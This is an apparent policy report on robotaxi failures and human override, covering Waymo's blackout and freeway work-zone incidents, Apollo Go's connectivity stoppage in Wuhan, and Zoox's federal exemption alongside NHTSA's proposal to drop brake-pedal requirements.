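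The DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now also limit a fleet's size, its hours, its area or the weather in which it runs. Capping the number of cars during a major outage would shorten the queue without ending the service. Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice carries no set penalty, and the California State Assembly paper found it unclear what the DMV would do with one.

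Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules, since its cars had handled most signals and it had already made improvements. The city wanted companies to write emergency plans in proportion to fleet size and test them in joint exercises. The city's case is stronger because the July and November stoppages had different causes from the blackout, so fixing the last failure was not enough. An earthquake could combine dark signals, blocked roads and lost communications on the same day.

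### Wuhan: when the link itself fails

Apollo Go's stoppage in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 was comparable in scale but had a different cause. Cars began to stop at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026), and some stopped on an expressway. 凤凰网 reports that the cars had lost contact with the company's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. The police statement mentioned only a "system malfunction", so the technical explanation is less certain than Waymo's.

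More remote workers would have shortened the wait in San Francisco, but they could not have helped cars in Wuhan that had no connection to them. Stopping was also more dangerous in Wuhan, because drivers on an elevated road do not expect a stationary car. Several vehicles rear-ended stopped vehicles, though police reported no injuries.

Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. One passenger, whose car had stopped after a turn, saw a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger used the SOS button to reach customer service, then opened the door and got out, according to AP. Getting out was reasonable on a city street but could be deadly on an expressway. Waymo tells riders in a stopped car to stay belted in, but lets them decide to leave.

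The final draft of China's mandatory safety standard, completed in June, addresses this failure by requiring the ADS to work out a reasonable response with its own equipment if communications are unstable or remote help fails. This deals with the cause more directly than California's deadlines for answering calls, since a car that can reach the roadside alone does not need anyone to answer. Some stoppages would remain, because the roadside may be full or flooded.

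A few weeks after the Apollo Go stoppage, Beijing froze new permits, which also prevented other companies from adding robotaxis or entering new cities, according to a Bloomberg report carried in The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. The freeze gave regulators time to look for the same weakness elsewhere, but it held back firms whose cars had not failed.

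### Is the steering wheel worth keeping for recovery?

San Francisco's responders have moved many stalled robotaxis using the controls inside them, according to SFMTA's *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency warns that police and firefighters may be unable to move cars without such controls unless they are towed, and that these cars could do much more harm in a fleet-wide failure. A person at the scene who can drive the car is most useful when remote help is overloaded and tow trucks are stuck in the same traffic.

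A thief could use the same controls as a firefighter. Waymo's authorisation step reduces that risk, but it depends on staff being able to tell a real responder from an impostor. It also creates the delay seen in San Francisco. Waymo could give emergency services a secure code or key that unlocks manual mode without a call. A stolen key would be a danger, though the company could cancel it and track the car.

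Removing the steering wheel would not end misuse. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis without access to the controls, by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Keeping the wheel also makes an immobilised car easier to recover, because someone can get in and drive it.

A more serious objection is that the steering wheel makes it convenient for companies to leave moving stalled cars to public employees. The firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo car instead of doing their assigned jobs, on a day when their department received 58% more calls than usual. City leaders complained that responders had become "default roadside assistance", and Waymo agreed at the March hearing that companies rely on them too much, according to SFCTA, the county transport authority. Waymo's own crews and tow trucks did most of the retrievals in December, but responders had to deal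 with cars in their way before those crews arrived.

That is a reason to require more roadside staff, not to remove the controls. An ambulance crew on a blocked street needs the quickest way to clear it, even if someone else should have done the work. The companies' new reports on stalled cars should show how often responders still have to move them, at least for cars that cannot drive away by themselves.

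## Waymo on California freeways, 2026: work zones and a state ban

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars sent more requests for help than its staff could answer. On freeways in 2026, the cars drove into lanes that road crews had closed. A car that misidentifies a closed lane as open would not be prompted to request help.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Passengers could travel 45 miles on US 101 from near San Francisco City Hall to San Jose's airport, Police1 reported. A year later, Waymo offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). By 17 November 2026 it had paused freeway driving in all five.

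| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned work zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 12 June | Waymo reports a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software; cars start returning to freeways on 25 June |
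| Late July | Public freeway rides begin to return |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | An order from California's DMV takes effect |
| 17 November | The order becomes public |
| Late November | Waymo recalls 4,488 vehicles |

News reports count November's pause as the second of the year. But Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also describes freeway restrictions after the Phoenix events in April, without giving their extent. Waymo lifted those restrictions after changing its operations to handle closures better. The Bay Area entries followed within a month.

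### What went wrong in April and May

Waymo gives two causes in the recall report. Sometimes the ADS failed to recognise the work zone. At other times it gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, and so drove between the cones. Better sensors would not correct the second error, which lies in how the software ranks dangers. The school bus fault of 2025 was similar, because the software put clearing the road ahead of its duty to wait.

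Elliot Slade was a passenger on one of these drives in May. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), he recalls that his car reached the roadworks about five minutes into a trip on US 101. It tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo". The car then left the work zone and took an exit into a residential area. The failed merge is consistent with the ranking error, since the ADS may have treated the traffic beside it as the greater danger.

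### Why temporary closures are hard

In a work zone, much of what a Waymo car's sensors detect matches its stored map. The painted lines may still be there, and lidar shows a clear path because the crew has kept traffic out. Only the cones, signs and warning lights mark the area as closed. The ADS has to give these few small objects more weight than almost everything else it detects to keep the car out of the work zone. Crews also move their cones as the work proceeds, so what a car recorded on one trip may be out of date on the next.

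The ADS has less time to resolve the conflict at freeway speed. At 60 mph a car covers Waymo's stated sensor range of 500 metres in less than 19 seconds, and the ADS probably has to be much closer than that to recognise a cone.

Planned closures should be easier, because the road agency knows about them in advance. Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC7 Los Angeles that agencies feed construction data into exchanges that connect to vehicles. The California DMV's 2026 deployment regulations, set out in its *Order to Adopt*, already push companies towards using such data by requiring them to certify that they continually update their maps and consider reliable public information "when appropriate". But a data feed helps only if crews report what they have actually closed, and it cannot include closures that police improvise.

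### What the June update changed

Waymo was still developing a remedy when it reported the recall, and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Four days later, it began installing software meant to recognise work zones better, prioritise them better against other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures, and made remote assistance better able to help a car that had entered one.

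Slowing down is probably the most useful of these changes, because the car can do it when it only suspects a closure. In five seconds a car covers 134 metres at 60 mph but only 56 metres at 25 mph, when it also has about a sixth of the kinetic energy. The lower speed gives road workers more time to move and a remote worker more time to reply. However, a car that slows sharply for every stray cone could be hit from behind. Waymo therefore has to set a threshold for how strongly the car must suspect a closure before it slows, and the car will not slow for closures that fall below it.

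Waymo also said the update included "advanced scene recognition" (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*). Public rides resumed about a month after the first cars returned to freeways, so Waymo probably drove without paying passengers at first. Three months later, three cars entered the closure near Burlingame.

Waymo issued its latest recall after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and it has no final fix yet (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The June recall had already described 13 entries, so the 11 cannot be the total for the year. They may be the entries since the June update, in which case the Burlingame cars account for only three of them.

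### When the car has no question to send

An ADS that has not recognised a closure will not request remote assistance for it, and one that has ranked the hazards wrongly may not request help either, because it has already selected a path. More staff might have helped in San Francisco, and better training might have helped in Austin, but neither helps when the ADS doesn't send a request.

Even if a car detects a problem and asks a human for advice, the answer may come too late, because at 60 mph the car travels 27 metres every second. In Austin the car could wait beside the school bus for as long as it needed, but a car that stops in a freeway lane to wait for advice creates a new hazard.

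A passenger can request a stop before the ADS detects its mistake. Slade could see the cones and hear the shouting, and a stop request might have ended the drive sooner. The ADS would still have had to select a place to stop, and might have searched for an exit, as it eventually did. Stopping in the closed lane would have left the car near the road crew, but at least not moving at speed.

Waymo did not state in the recall report whether a rider or remote worker intervened in any of the 13 entries. Slade's published account includes no stop request, call to support or contact from remote staff. In their statements to reporters about Burlingame, Waymo and the DMV also did not say whether anyone tried to intervene. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these overrides failed or nobody used them. The DMV can find out, because its rules let it demand video of an incident and an account of the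 measures taken to resolve it.

### Police block a car on Interstate 280

People outside the car did intervene on 6 November. California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers were holding back northbound traffic near John Daly Boulevard in a routine traffic break while a crew cleared debris, and a Waymo car tried to get past them. According to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, several officers moved their cruisers to block it, and one swerved into the gap it was heading for. The car then rejoined the queue.

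This worked because the ADS avoids hitting other vehicles, so the officers could direct the robotaxi without access to its controls. To do this, they had to put their own cars in the way of a vehicle that had misread the situation. CHP said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

Accounts of the video differ. Barmann describes a car trying to speed past in the fast lane, while Potter describes one that edged towards an opening and hesitated. If the car hesitated, the ADS may have been uncertain enough to request help, but neither account establishes whether it requested any.

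The June update might not have covered this traffic break. It improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and a traffic break has no cones or roadworks. A map update would not have helped either, because the patrol cars formed the barrier as they drove.

### The state's order

The California DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The order removed freeways from the operational design domain (ODD) of every driverless Waymo car in the state but did not affect service on surface streets.

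The DMV normally has to give 30 days' written notice before it restricts a deployment permit. It can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", the phrase it used about Waymo. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

The order took effect six days after the Burlingame entries, while Cruise's suspension came 22 days after its crash. Six days is fast for a regulator, but an operator can act faster. In May, Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes. In November, at least one Waymo car, the one that tried to pass the police, was still on a freeway the day after the Burlingame entries.

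DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the incursions had continued despite "a prior restriction and corrective actions" after the May events (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The earlier restriction was probably Waymo's own, since the company said in June that it had limited freeway driving voluntarily (Quartz, 2026). If so, Waymo decided for itself when its cars were ready to return in the summer, and the main change in November was that it now has to convince the DMV.

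### Shrinking the ODD instead of taking the wheel

Restricting the operational design domain (ODD) protects a road crew from every robotaxi the restriction covers, including those that would not have recognised the closure, whereas a safety driver who sees the cones can steer only one car away from them.

With the restriction, the ADS also no longer has to judge whether a freeway lane is closed, which it sometimes gets wrong because it can misread cones and signs. It only has to check whether a road is a freeway, which is marked on the map and rarely changes. Shrinking the ODD therefore suits errors that the car does not recognise, provided that people can identify a type of road, an area or a time of day in which those errors happen.

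The order also stops all the freeway trips that would have gone well. Passengers lose the service to San Francisco's airport, and some will travel with human drivers instead, as Slade did on the night of his ride. If Waymo's cars are safer than those drivers on freeways, the ban could cause some crashes while preventing others. Nobody outside Waymo can work out whether it would prevent more than it causes, because the company's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets.

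The DMV could have chosen a narrower restriction, such as shorter hours or a test driver in the car. If most closures happen at night, a ban on night freeway driving would have avoided most of them while restricting service less, but debris can fall on a road at any hour. Operational measures aimed at closures had also failed to stop cars from entering them again, first after April and then after June. A general freeway ban was therefore reasonable until Waymo could show why its cars were still entering closures.

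### Waymo's reply and what would lift the ban

Waymo said that the recent encounters on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving. It said it had also restricted freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed how its cars perform there. The April and May entries caused no collisions or injuries either, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

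Including Burlingame, that record covers 16 entries, too few to establish much about the risk, though it is reassuring about those drives. If one entry in ten led to a collision, and the entries were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of no collisions in 16 entries. People working in a closed lane also rely on the closure for protection and may not be watching for a car coming through it.

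Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so past miles may not describe the present system. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), he says robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. That is a much stricter standard than the DMV has set for lifting this order.

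KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. Its cars must be able to detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Under the regulations, Waymo submits data on how it has corrected the faults, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied with the corrections. The regulations set no specific threshold for this decision, whereas a company that wants to add a new type of road to its permit must submit an updated safety case and complete at least 25,000 miles of testing.

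A useful test would count closures instead of miles, because a car can drive thousands of freeway miles without encountering one. If Waymo's cars encountered 3,000 closures and entered none, the company could be about 95% confident that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. The list of closures should come from road agencies and crews, because a list based on the cars' own detections would omit closures they failed to recognise.

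Waymo can collect some of this evidence now, since it is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. But whenever a specialist steers away from the cones, Waymo has to use simulation to judge whether the ADS would have stayed out of the work zone by itself. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reported that Waymo's driverless cars were still off the freeways on 30 November.

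## Zoox and the proposal to drop the brake pedal

Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or brake pedal, unlike the Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, which had both but nobody in the driver's seat. Zoox riders can ask for a stop but cannot brake, and a police officer cannot get in and drive the car away. On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the brake-pedal requirement for cars that no human can drive. A month later it allowed Zoox to run its robotaxis commercially.

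### Vehicle standards written for a driver

No US agency approves a car's design before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and NHTSA can check this afterwards. The standards cover only a small part of a vehicle, but NHTSA notes that the rest must also be free of unreasonable safety risks. Waymo and Cruise recalled their software under that broader duty, because no FMVSS yet governs how an ADS drives.

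The standards are hard to apply to a car that has no controls. In a letter to Google, NHTSA (2016) explained that the drafters of the standards could reasonably assume every vehicle would have a steering wheel, an accelerator and a brake pedal, almost always at the front left seat. Many of the rules require a device to be at or near the driver. If there is no driver's seat, the manufacturer may not know where the device belongs, and NHTSA may be unable to run its usual tests.

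A manufacturer whose car does not comply can ask NHTSA for one of two exemptions. One allows the car on public roads for research or demonstrations, usually under strict conditions. The other, under a regulation known as Part 555, lets a company sell or deploy a limited number of cars for a limited time. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*, an application under Part 555 must rest on one of four legal grounds, and NHTSA must find that the exemption serves the public interest and the aims of the safety law.

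GM had earlier designed the Origin for Cruise with no steering wheel or pedals. It dropped the vehicle in 2024, partly because it did not know whether regulators would allow it. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said the company "thought it was better to get rid of that risk", Fortune (2024) reported.

### A car with no driver's seat

Zoox designed its vehicle as a robotaxi from the start. It is a box-shaped electric car that can drive in either direction, with two rows of two seats facing each other. Its top speed is 75 mph, according to Carrier Management (2026). Two of the four seats always face backwards, so riders in them have to turn their heads to see the road ahead.

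Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) lists a touchscreen beside each seat, an emergency call button above each row and emergency door handles at opposite corners of the cabin. The button connects riders to Zoox's support staff. Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, said in 2024 that the company can remotely command a car to pull over or drive to a particular place. A rider can therefore have the car stopped by calling for help, but someone must first answer and understand the problem. Waymo's *In-car features* says riders can also tap "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen, and the car will look for a safe place to stop.

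Emergency responders cannot climb into a Zoox and drive it. Zoox's plan for police and emergency crews (2025) lists recorded messages that its remote staff can play outside the car. One explains how to open the doors in an emergency by breaking the glass covering a handle and then pulling the handle and the door together. The Next Web (2026) reported that a redesign in June 2026 added a speaker and microphone at the door so that responders can talk with Zoox's support staff.

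Evans said that someone has to tow a stuck car if remote help cannot free it, though she called such cases very rare. When NHTSA (2025) gave Zoox permission for public demonstrations, it required the company to have field staff ready to go to any car, take control and move it to a safe place. It allowed remote driving only for recovery, repositioning and other short field operations, which Zoox calls "Rovebot operation". Zoox told Senator Markey that its remote staff cannot move a car directly, which can be true if only field staff near the car use the Rovebot controls.

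A firefighter who finds a Zoox in the way must therefore wait for the company to move it or for a tow truck. During San Francisco's blackout, firefighters also had to wait for Waymo's authorisation, but they could then drive the car away themselves.

### The smoke recall

In June 2026 a Zoox car drove into heavy smoke at an emergency scene. It braked hard while trying to steer away and then stopped, according to Maxwell's *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco* (2026). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car then reversed with a remote worker's guidance before responders put out cones to close two of the three through-lanes.

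Zoox's 2025 permission had barred the cars from operating in heavy smoke, except when they encountered it unexpectedly. A dispatcher can keep cars off the road when the forecast is bad, but smoke from a fire can cover a street within minutes. The ADS itself then has to detect that it is about to leave its operational design domain. Zoox's ADS failed to do this in time, much as Waymo's cars failed to detect closed freeway lanes.

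A brake pedal might have helped a rider who was facing forwards and saw the smoke before the software responded to it. It would not have helped get the car out, which required reverse gear and a view behind. The remote worker was able to help because the car had already stopped.

Zoox reported the fault to NHTSA on 8 July and recalled its whole fleet for a software update. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) lists 105 vehicles. Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, but this is limited reassurance because the fleet is so small. If 105 cars encountered one such scene a year, 2,500 cars would encounter about 24 at the same rate.

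### From self-certification to an exemption

Zoox certified in 2022 that its robotaxi met all the standards. NHTSA disagreed and opened an inquiry. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox maintained that it had certified the cars in good faith under a reasonable reading of the rules. It acknowledged NHTSA's view that a car without a driver still needs certain hand and foot controls, windscreen wipers and mirrors. Zoox ran the cars on public roads throughout the dispute, which shows how much self-certification leaves to the manufacturer until the regulator acts.

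In August 2025, NHTSA granted Zoox the demonstration exemption and required it to remove or cover every statement that the car complied with all the standards. NHTSA then closed its inquiry.

The permission came with 28 conditions, several of which concern human override. Zoox could run the cars only while a trained remote assistant was on duty, attentive at all times and ready to make each car stop, stay stopped or pull over. Watching cars that rarely fail would have the weakness Bainbridge described, but the work is easier to sustain if alerts direct the assistant to a particular car. Zoox also had to report any car that stood in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and needed help to continue. San Francisco has been trying to get this kind of data about Waymo.

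Zoox could not keep any fares under that permission, so it also applied for a commercial exemption. NHTSA granted it with these terms:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Period | 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 |
| Number of cars | Up to 2,500 in each 12-month period |
| Standards | Exemption from parts of eight FMVSS |
| Remote staff | All must be in the United States |
| Reporting | Extra reports on problems such as crashes and inappropriate stops |
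| Public information | Maps of where the cars operate |
| Ownership | No sales to the public |
| Operating permissions | NHTSA issues "Operational Authorizations" that it can update and expand |

NHTSA's announcement specifies a limit of 2,500 cars a year for two years, so Zoox may deploy up to 5,000 in total. TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* reported this total correctly, but ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), an Associated Press story, gave 2,500 as the limit for the whole two years. Five thousand cars would be about 48 times the fleet Zoox recalled in July.

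The eight standards cover windscreen defrosting, windscreen wiping, lights, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, glazing and occupant crash protection. The changes NHTSA plans to the standards on interior impacts and crash protection concern sun visors and warning labels, so Zoox's exemption from those two may cover similarly minor details.

The legal basis for the exemption was NHTSA's (2026) finding that full compliance would prevent Zoox from deploying a car at least as safe overall as a compliant one. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's head, said Zoox's systems exceed the equivalent performance requirements, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system "will operate appropriately".

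Morrison's two remarks concern different questions, because a brake pedal both applies the brakes and lets a human decide when to apply them. NHTSA can test whether an electronic system stops a car as quickly as a pedal does. It is much harder to establish whether the ADS will brake whenever a careful person would, and the extra reporting and changeable permissions are a reasonable way to manage that uncertainty. NHTSA can also withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems.

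The requirement for US-based remote staff changes little for Zoox, whose remote staff were already all in the country. It would have mattered more for Waymo, but Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals, so they need no exemption.

### What Zoox has done since

Zoox was due to start charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August 2026. Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026) reported that fares would match the "comfort" tier of other ride-hailing services, which typically costs 20% to 40% more than a standard ride. In September the company began serving its first airport, also in Las Vegas, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026).

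Zoox has moved more slowly elsewhere. CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come* reported on 13 November that the company's first riders in Atlanta are employees and their families and friends. *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) reports that Zoox began there later that month with the same restriction.

On 7 December Zoox extended its San Francisco service to eight more neighbourhoods, with cars running from 7 a.m. to 2 a.m. These rides are still free and open only to people from a waiting list. Even with the federal exemption, Zoox needs state and local approvals before it can charge.

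Zoox says about one million people have now ridden in its vehicles, up from just over half a million at the end of July. Its factory near San Francisco can reportedly build up to 10,000 cars a year, four times the number the exemption allows. To build at that rate for the US market, Zoox would need a higher limit or a change in the standards.

### What the brake proposal would change

FMVSS No. 135, the 1995 brake standard for cars and light trucks, requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. NHTSA's proposal would keep both requirements for vehicles with manually operated driving controls and remove them for vehicles without. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* confirms that an automated car with a steering wheel would still need a brake pedal.

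The proposal would require equipment on board to apply the brakes in a car without manual controls. The law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), explains that this rules out relying on commands from outside the car. Without this rule, a company could build a car that brakes only when a remote driver sends a signal. If that car lost its connection, as Apollo Go's robotaxis did in Wuhan, it would be far more dangerous than they were because it couldn't brake.

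A car without a brake pedal would still have to stop within the same distances as any other. Testers now start measuring when someone applies force to the pedal. For these cars, they would start when the electronic braking command is sent, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

This tests the brakes but not the software's decision to use them. In Tempe, Uber's software delayed braking for one second after it recognised the danger, and the car covered almost 20 metres in that time. A stopping-distance test that started with the braking command would have left out that distance. NHTSA acknowledges that its proposal does not address whether an ADS brakes appropriately in a given situation, and it is working on separate performance standards for that.

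The parking brake would no longer have to work by friction, so it could be a mechanical lock in the drivetrain. It would still have to hold the car for five minutes on a 20% slope and stay engaged by mechanical means alone if the power failed.

The proposal would also require the brake warning light to be visible from every seat. NHTSA reasons that passengers need the warning to decide whether and how to use the vehicle. It is asking whether an app notification or another alert in the car would work better. A spoken warning would be more useful than a light to blind riders and anyone looking at a phone.

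A warning helps only if the passenger can act on it. An NHTSA representative told Jalopnik, for *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes*, that the agency expects passengers to have some way to direct the car to stop. But in a footnote to the proposal, NHTSA says it "is taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should do so or how the ADS should respond. It plans to rely on its power to order recalls for now, and on ADS standards later. Under the proposal, every passenger would see a warning of a brake fault, but the brake rules would not require a button to end the ride.

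NHTSA (2026) extended the public comment period by a month, to 26 August. Until a final rule takes effect, a car without a brake pedal needs an exemption.

### What happens to the conditions when the rule changes

NHTSA can set conditions for Zoox on reporting, maps and US-based staff because Zoox needs an exemption. The agency has proposed or planned changes to the other standards that stand in the way of cars without manual controls, and says these changes may make exemptions for individual vehicles unnecessary. A company could then certify a car without a steering wheel itself, as Waymo's suppliers can with conventional cars, and would no longer have to accept special conditions in return for permission.

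Performance standards for the ADS could replace those conditions. Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029, and NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to speed up the work. If the equipment rules change first, cars without controls could for a time face neither exemption conditions nor a federal test of how they drive. States could still restrict the cars, and NHTSA could still order recalls.

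On the day it published the brake proposal, NHTSA also withdrew a planned voluntary programme that would have offered exemptions in return for more reporting and disclosure. Industry groups had called the reporting a burden, and the agency expected few companies to join. The National Safety Council, a non-profit safety group, had wanted the programme to be mandatory, arguing that "unproven" technology should not operate in unpredictable conditions on public roads.

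The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, raised a more basic objection in comments on an earlier NHTSA notice, accusing the agency of treating existing standards as a "barrier" while refusing to write new ones for a new class of vehicle (Center for Auto Safety, 2019). NHTSA has since started on new standards, which answers part of the criticism, but the order in which the rules arrive still matters. The simplest solution would be to keep the most useful exemption conditions, especially the reports on stops and crashes, until the performance standards are ready.

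### How a passenger's stop request should work

An industry group proposed an answer to the question NHTSA has left open. Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019) recommends that every commercial robotaxi without a driver have an emergency stop that passengers can reach and use at all times. It describes the following sequence:

1. A passenger asks for an emergency stop.
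2. The car responds at once, by slowing down or with a spoken message, so that the passenger knows it has registered the request.
3. The ADS looks for a place to stop immediately outside the flow of traffic.
4. If it finds none, it makes a controlled stop in its lane.
5. The car may turn on its hazard lights and wait for the operator's permission before moving again.

The consortium had in mind emergencies such as a fire in the cabin, violence between passengers or a collapsed bridge ahead. The first two have nothing to do with how well the ADS drives, so passengers would need a way to stop and get out even if the software never made a mistake.

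WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* compares the feature to the emergency button in a lift, whose passengers do not control or supervise the machine but can stop it or ask for help. The comparison describes the passenger's role well, but a robotaxi that stops in traffic can be hit from behind, a risk that a stopped lift does not normally face, so the ADS should choose where to stop.

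A pedal could stop the car sooner than a request to stop. The table compares the two at 25 and 45 mph, the highest speed limits on the roads covered by Zoox's 2025 permission in San Francisco and the Las Vegas area. It assumes a rider is watching the road and reacts in 2.4 seconds, the average for drivers without a warning. The pedal brakes at 7 metres per second squared and the ADS at 3. The call to remote staff adds an assumed ten seconds.

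| How the rider stops the car | Distance at 25 mph | Distance at 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal | 36 m | 77 m |
| Request that the ADS carries out in its lane | 48 m | 116 m |
| Call to remote staff, who order the same stop | 159 m | 317 m |

Most of the pedal's advantage over a direct request to stop comes from harder braking. An ADS could brake just as hard when the road behind is clear, and more gently when another car is close behind. An emergency call button cannot replace a stop request because a call is much slower. A call also depends on someone being free to answer, which was the problem for Apollo Go's passengers in Wuhan.

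Unlike a request through the ADS, the pedal would still work if the ADS ignored the passenger. A hard-wired stop button could provide much the same protection if it sent its command to the brakes without passing through the main driving software. It would also share the pedal's main drawback, which is that the car could not choose a better place to stop.

### Would a pedal within reach add risk?

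NHTSA argues that a manual control could create a safety risk through "intentional or unintentional misuse by a vehicle passenger". A rider might press the pedal by accident with a bag or an outstretched leg, or brake in panic at a safe manoeuvre. It is also unclear where the pedal should go in a car like the Zoox, because the row that faces forwards on one trip may face backwards on the next.

One incident shows that accidental use is a realistic concern. Evinced, a digital accessibility company, describes a Zoox ride in Las Vegas with Lucy Greco, who is blind. The only Braille label she found in the vehicle was on the emergency call button, and she pressed it just hard enough while reading to set off a call, which led to an awkward conversation with support staff. If the same light touch had applied the brakes in moving traffic, someone could have been hurt.

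The incident also shows that the risk depends on the design. Zoox could put the label beside the button or make the button stiffer. The consortium suggests warning labels, careful placement and controls that require two separate motions. But a cover that stops an accidental press may also stop a rider with limited use of their hands, so the consortium asks designers to consider accessibility.

Experience with ordinary cars weakens the case against giving passengers controls. Front-seat passengers have always been able to grab the steering wheel, and in many cars the handbrake, but very rarely do. However, passengers alone in a robotaxi have no driver beside them to object or correct a mistake, and a fleet that provides hundreds of thousands of rides a week will carry some who are drunk, frightened or curious. Zoox's 2025 permission reduced one part of this risk by excluding children under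 eight and requiring an adult to accompany anyone under 18.

AAMVA (2026), the association of US and Canadian officials who license drivers, register vehicles and enforce traffic law, opposes removing the manual brake. It wants passengers and responders to be able to brake by hand in an emergency, with manual controls taking priority. It also argues that NHTSA should first settle how a passenger's stop control and the car's own braking will work together, because designs that vary between companies would cause confusion.

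AAMVA is right about the order. A passenger in an emergency should not have to work out how a particular company's car stops. NHTSA could drop the brake pedal requirement and still require a stop control at every seat, immediate confirmation and a maximum time before the car begins to slow, while letting companies choose the hardware.

Giving manual controls priority is harder to justify. It would help when the passenger is right and the ADS is wrong, but it would be harmful when a passenger brakes hard in front of a truck that only the ADS has detected.

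### Weighing the dangers caught against the mistakes

Whether a control makes passengers safer depends on four quantities:

**Net benefit = (dangers caught × harm avoided each time) − (mistaken interventions × harm caused each time)**

The numbers in the next table are invented. They cover one million rides and measure harm in injuries.

| Control | Dangers caught | Injuries avoided per danger | Mistaken interventions | Injuries caused per mistake | Net injuries avoided |
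|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal | 4 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.01 | −3.0 |
| Stop request through the ADS | 2 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.001 | +0.5 |
| Stop request under a cover | 1.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.001 | +0.7 |
| Brake pedal in a car whose ADS is ten times worse | 40 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.01 | +15.0 |

In this example, the pedal catches twice as many dangers as the stop request but still causes more injuries than it prevents, because a sudden stop is ten times as likely to hurt someone as one that the ADS manages. It would cause as many injuries as it prevents at 200 mistaken interventions, or 50 for each danger caught. At 100, it would prevent one more injury than it causes and be the best of the three controls for the better ADS.

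The last row shows why a brake pedal can make sense in a prototype but not in a mature robotaxi. When the software fails often, an alert person has many chances to help. As the software improves, those chances become rarer, but passengers still drop bags on the pedal and mistake safe manoeuvres for dangerous ones as often as before, so the pedal can end up doing more harm than good.

NHTSA's argument therefore depends on how good the ADS is. Waymo's record suggests that serious mistakes by its system are rare, at least on surface streets, but the brake proposal would apply to any company's car without controls, so a company with a poor ADS could also omit the pedal. This is another reason to have performance standards in place before the equipment rules change.

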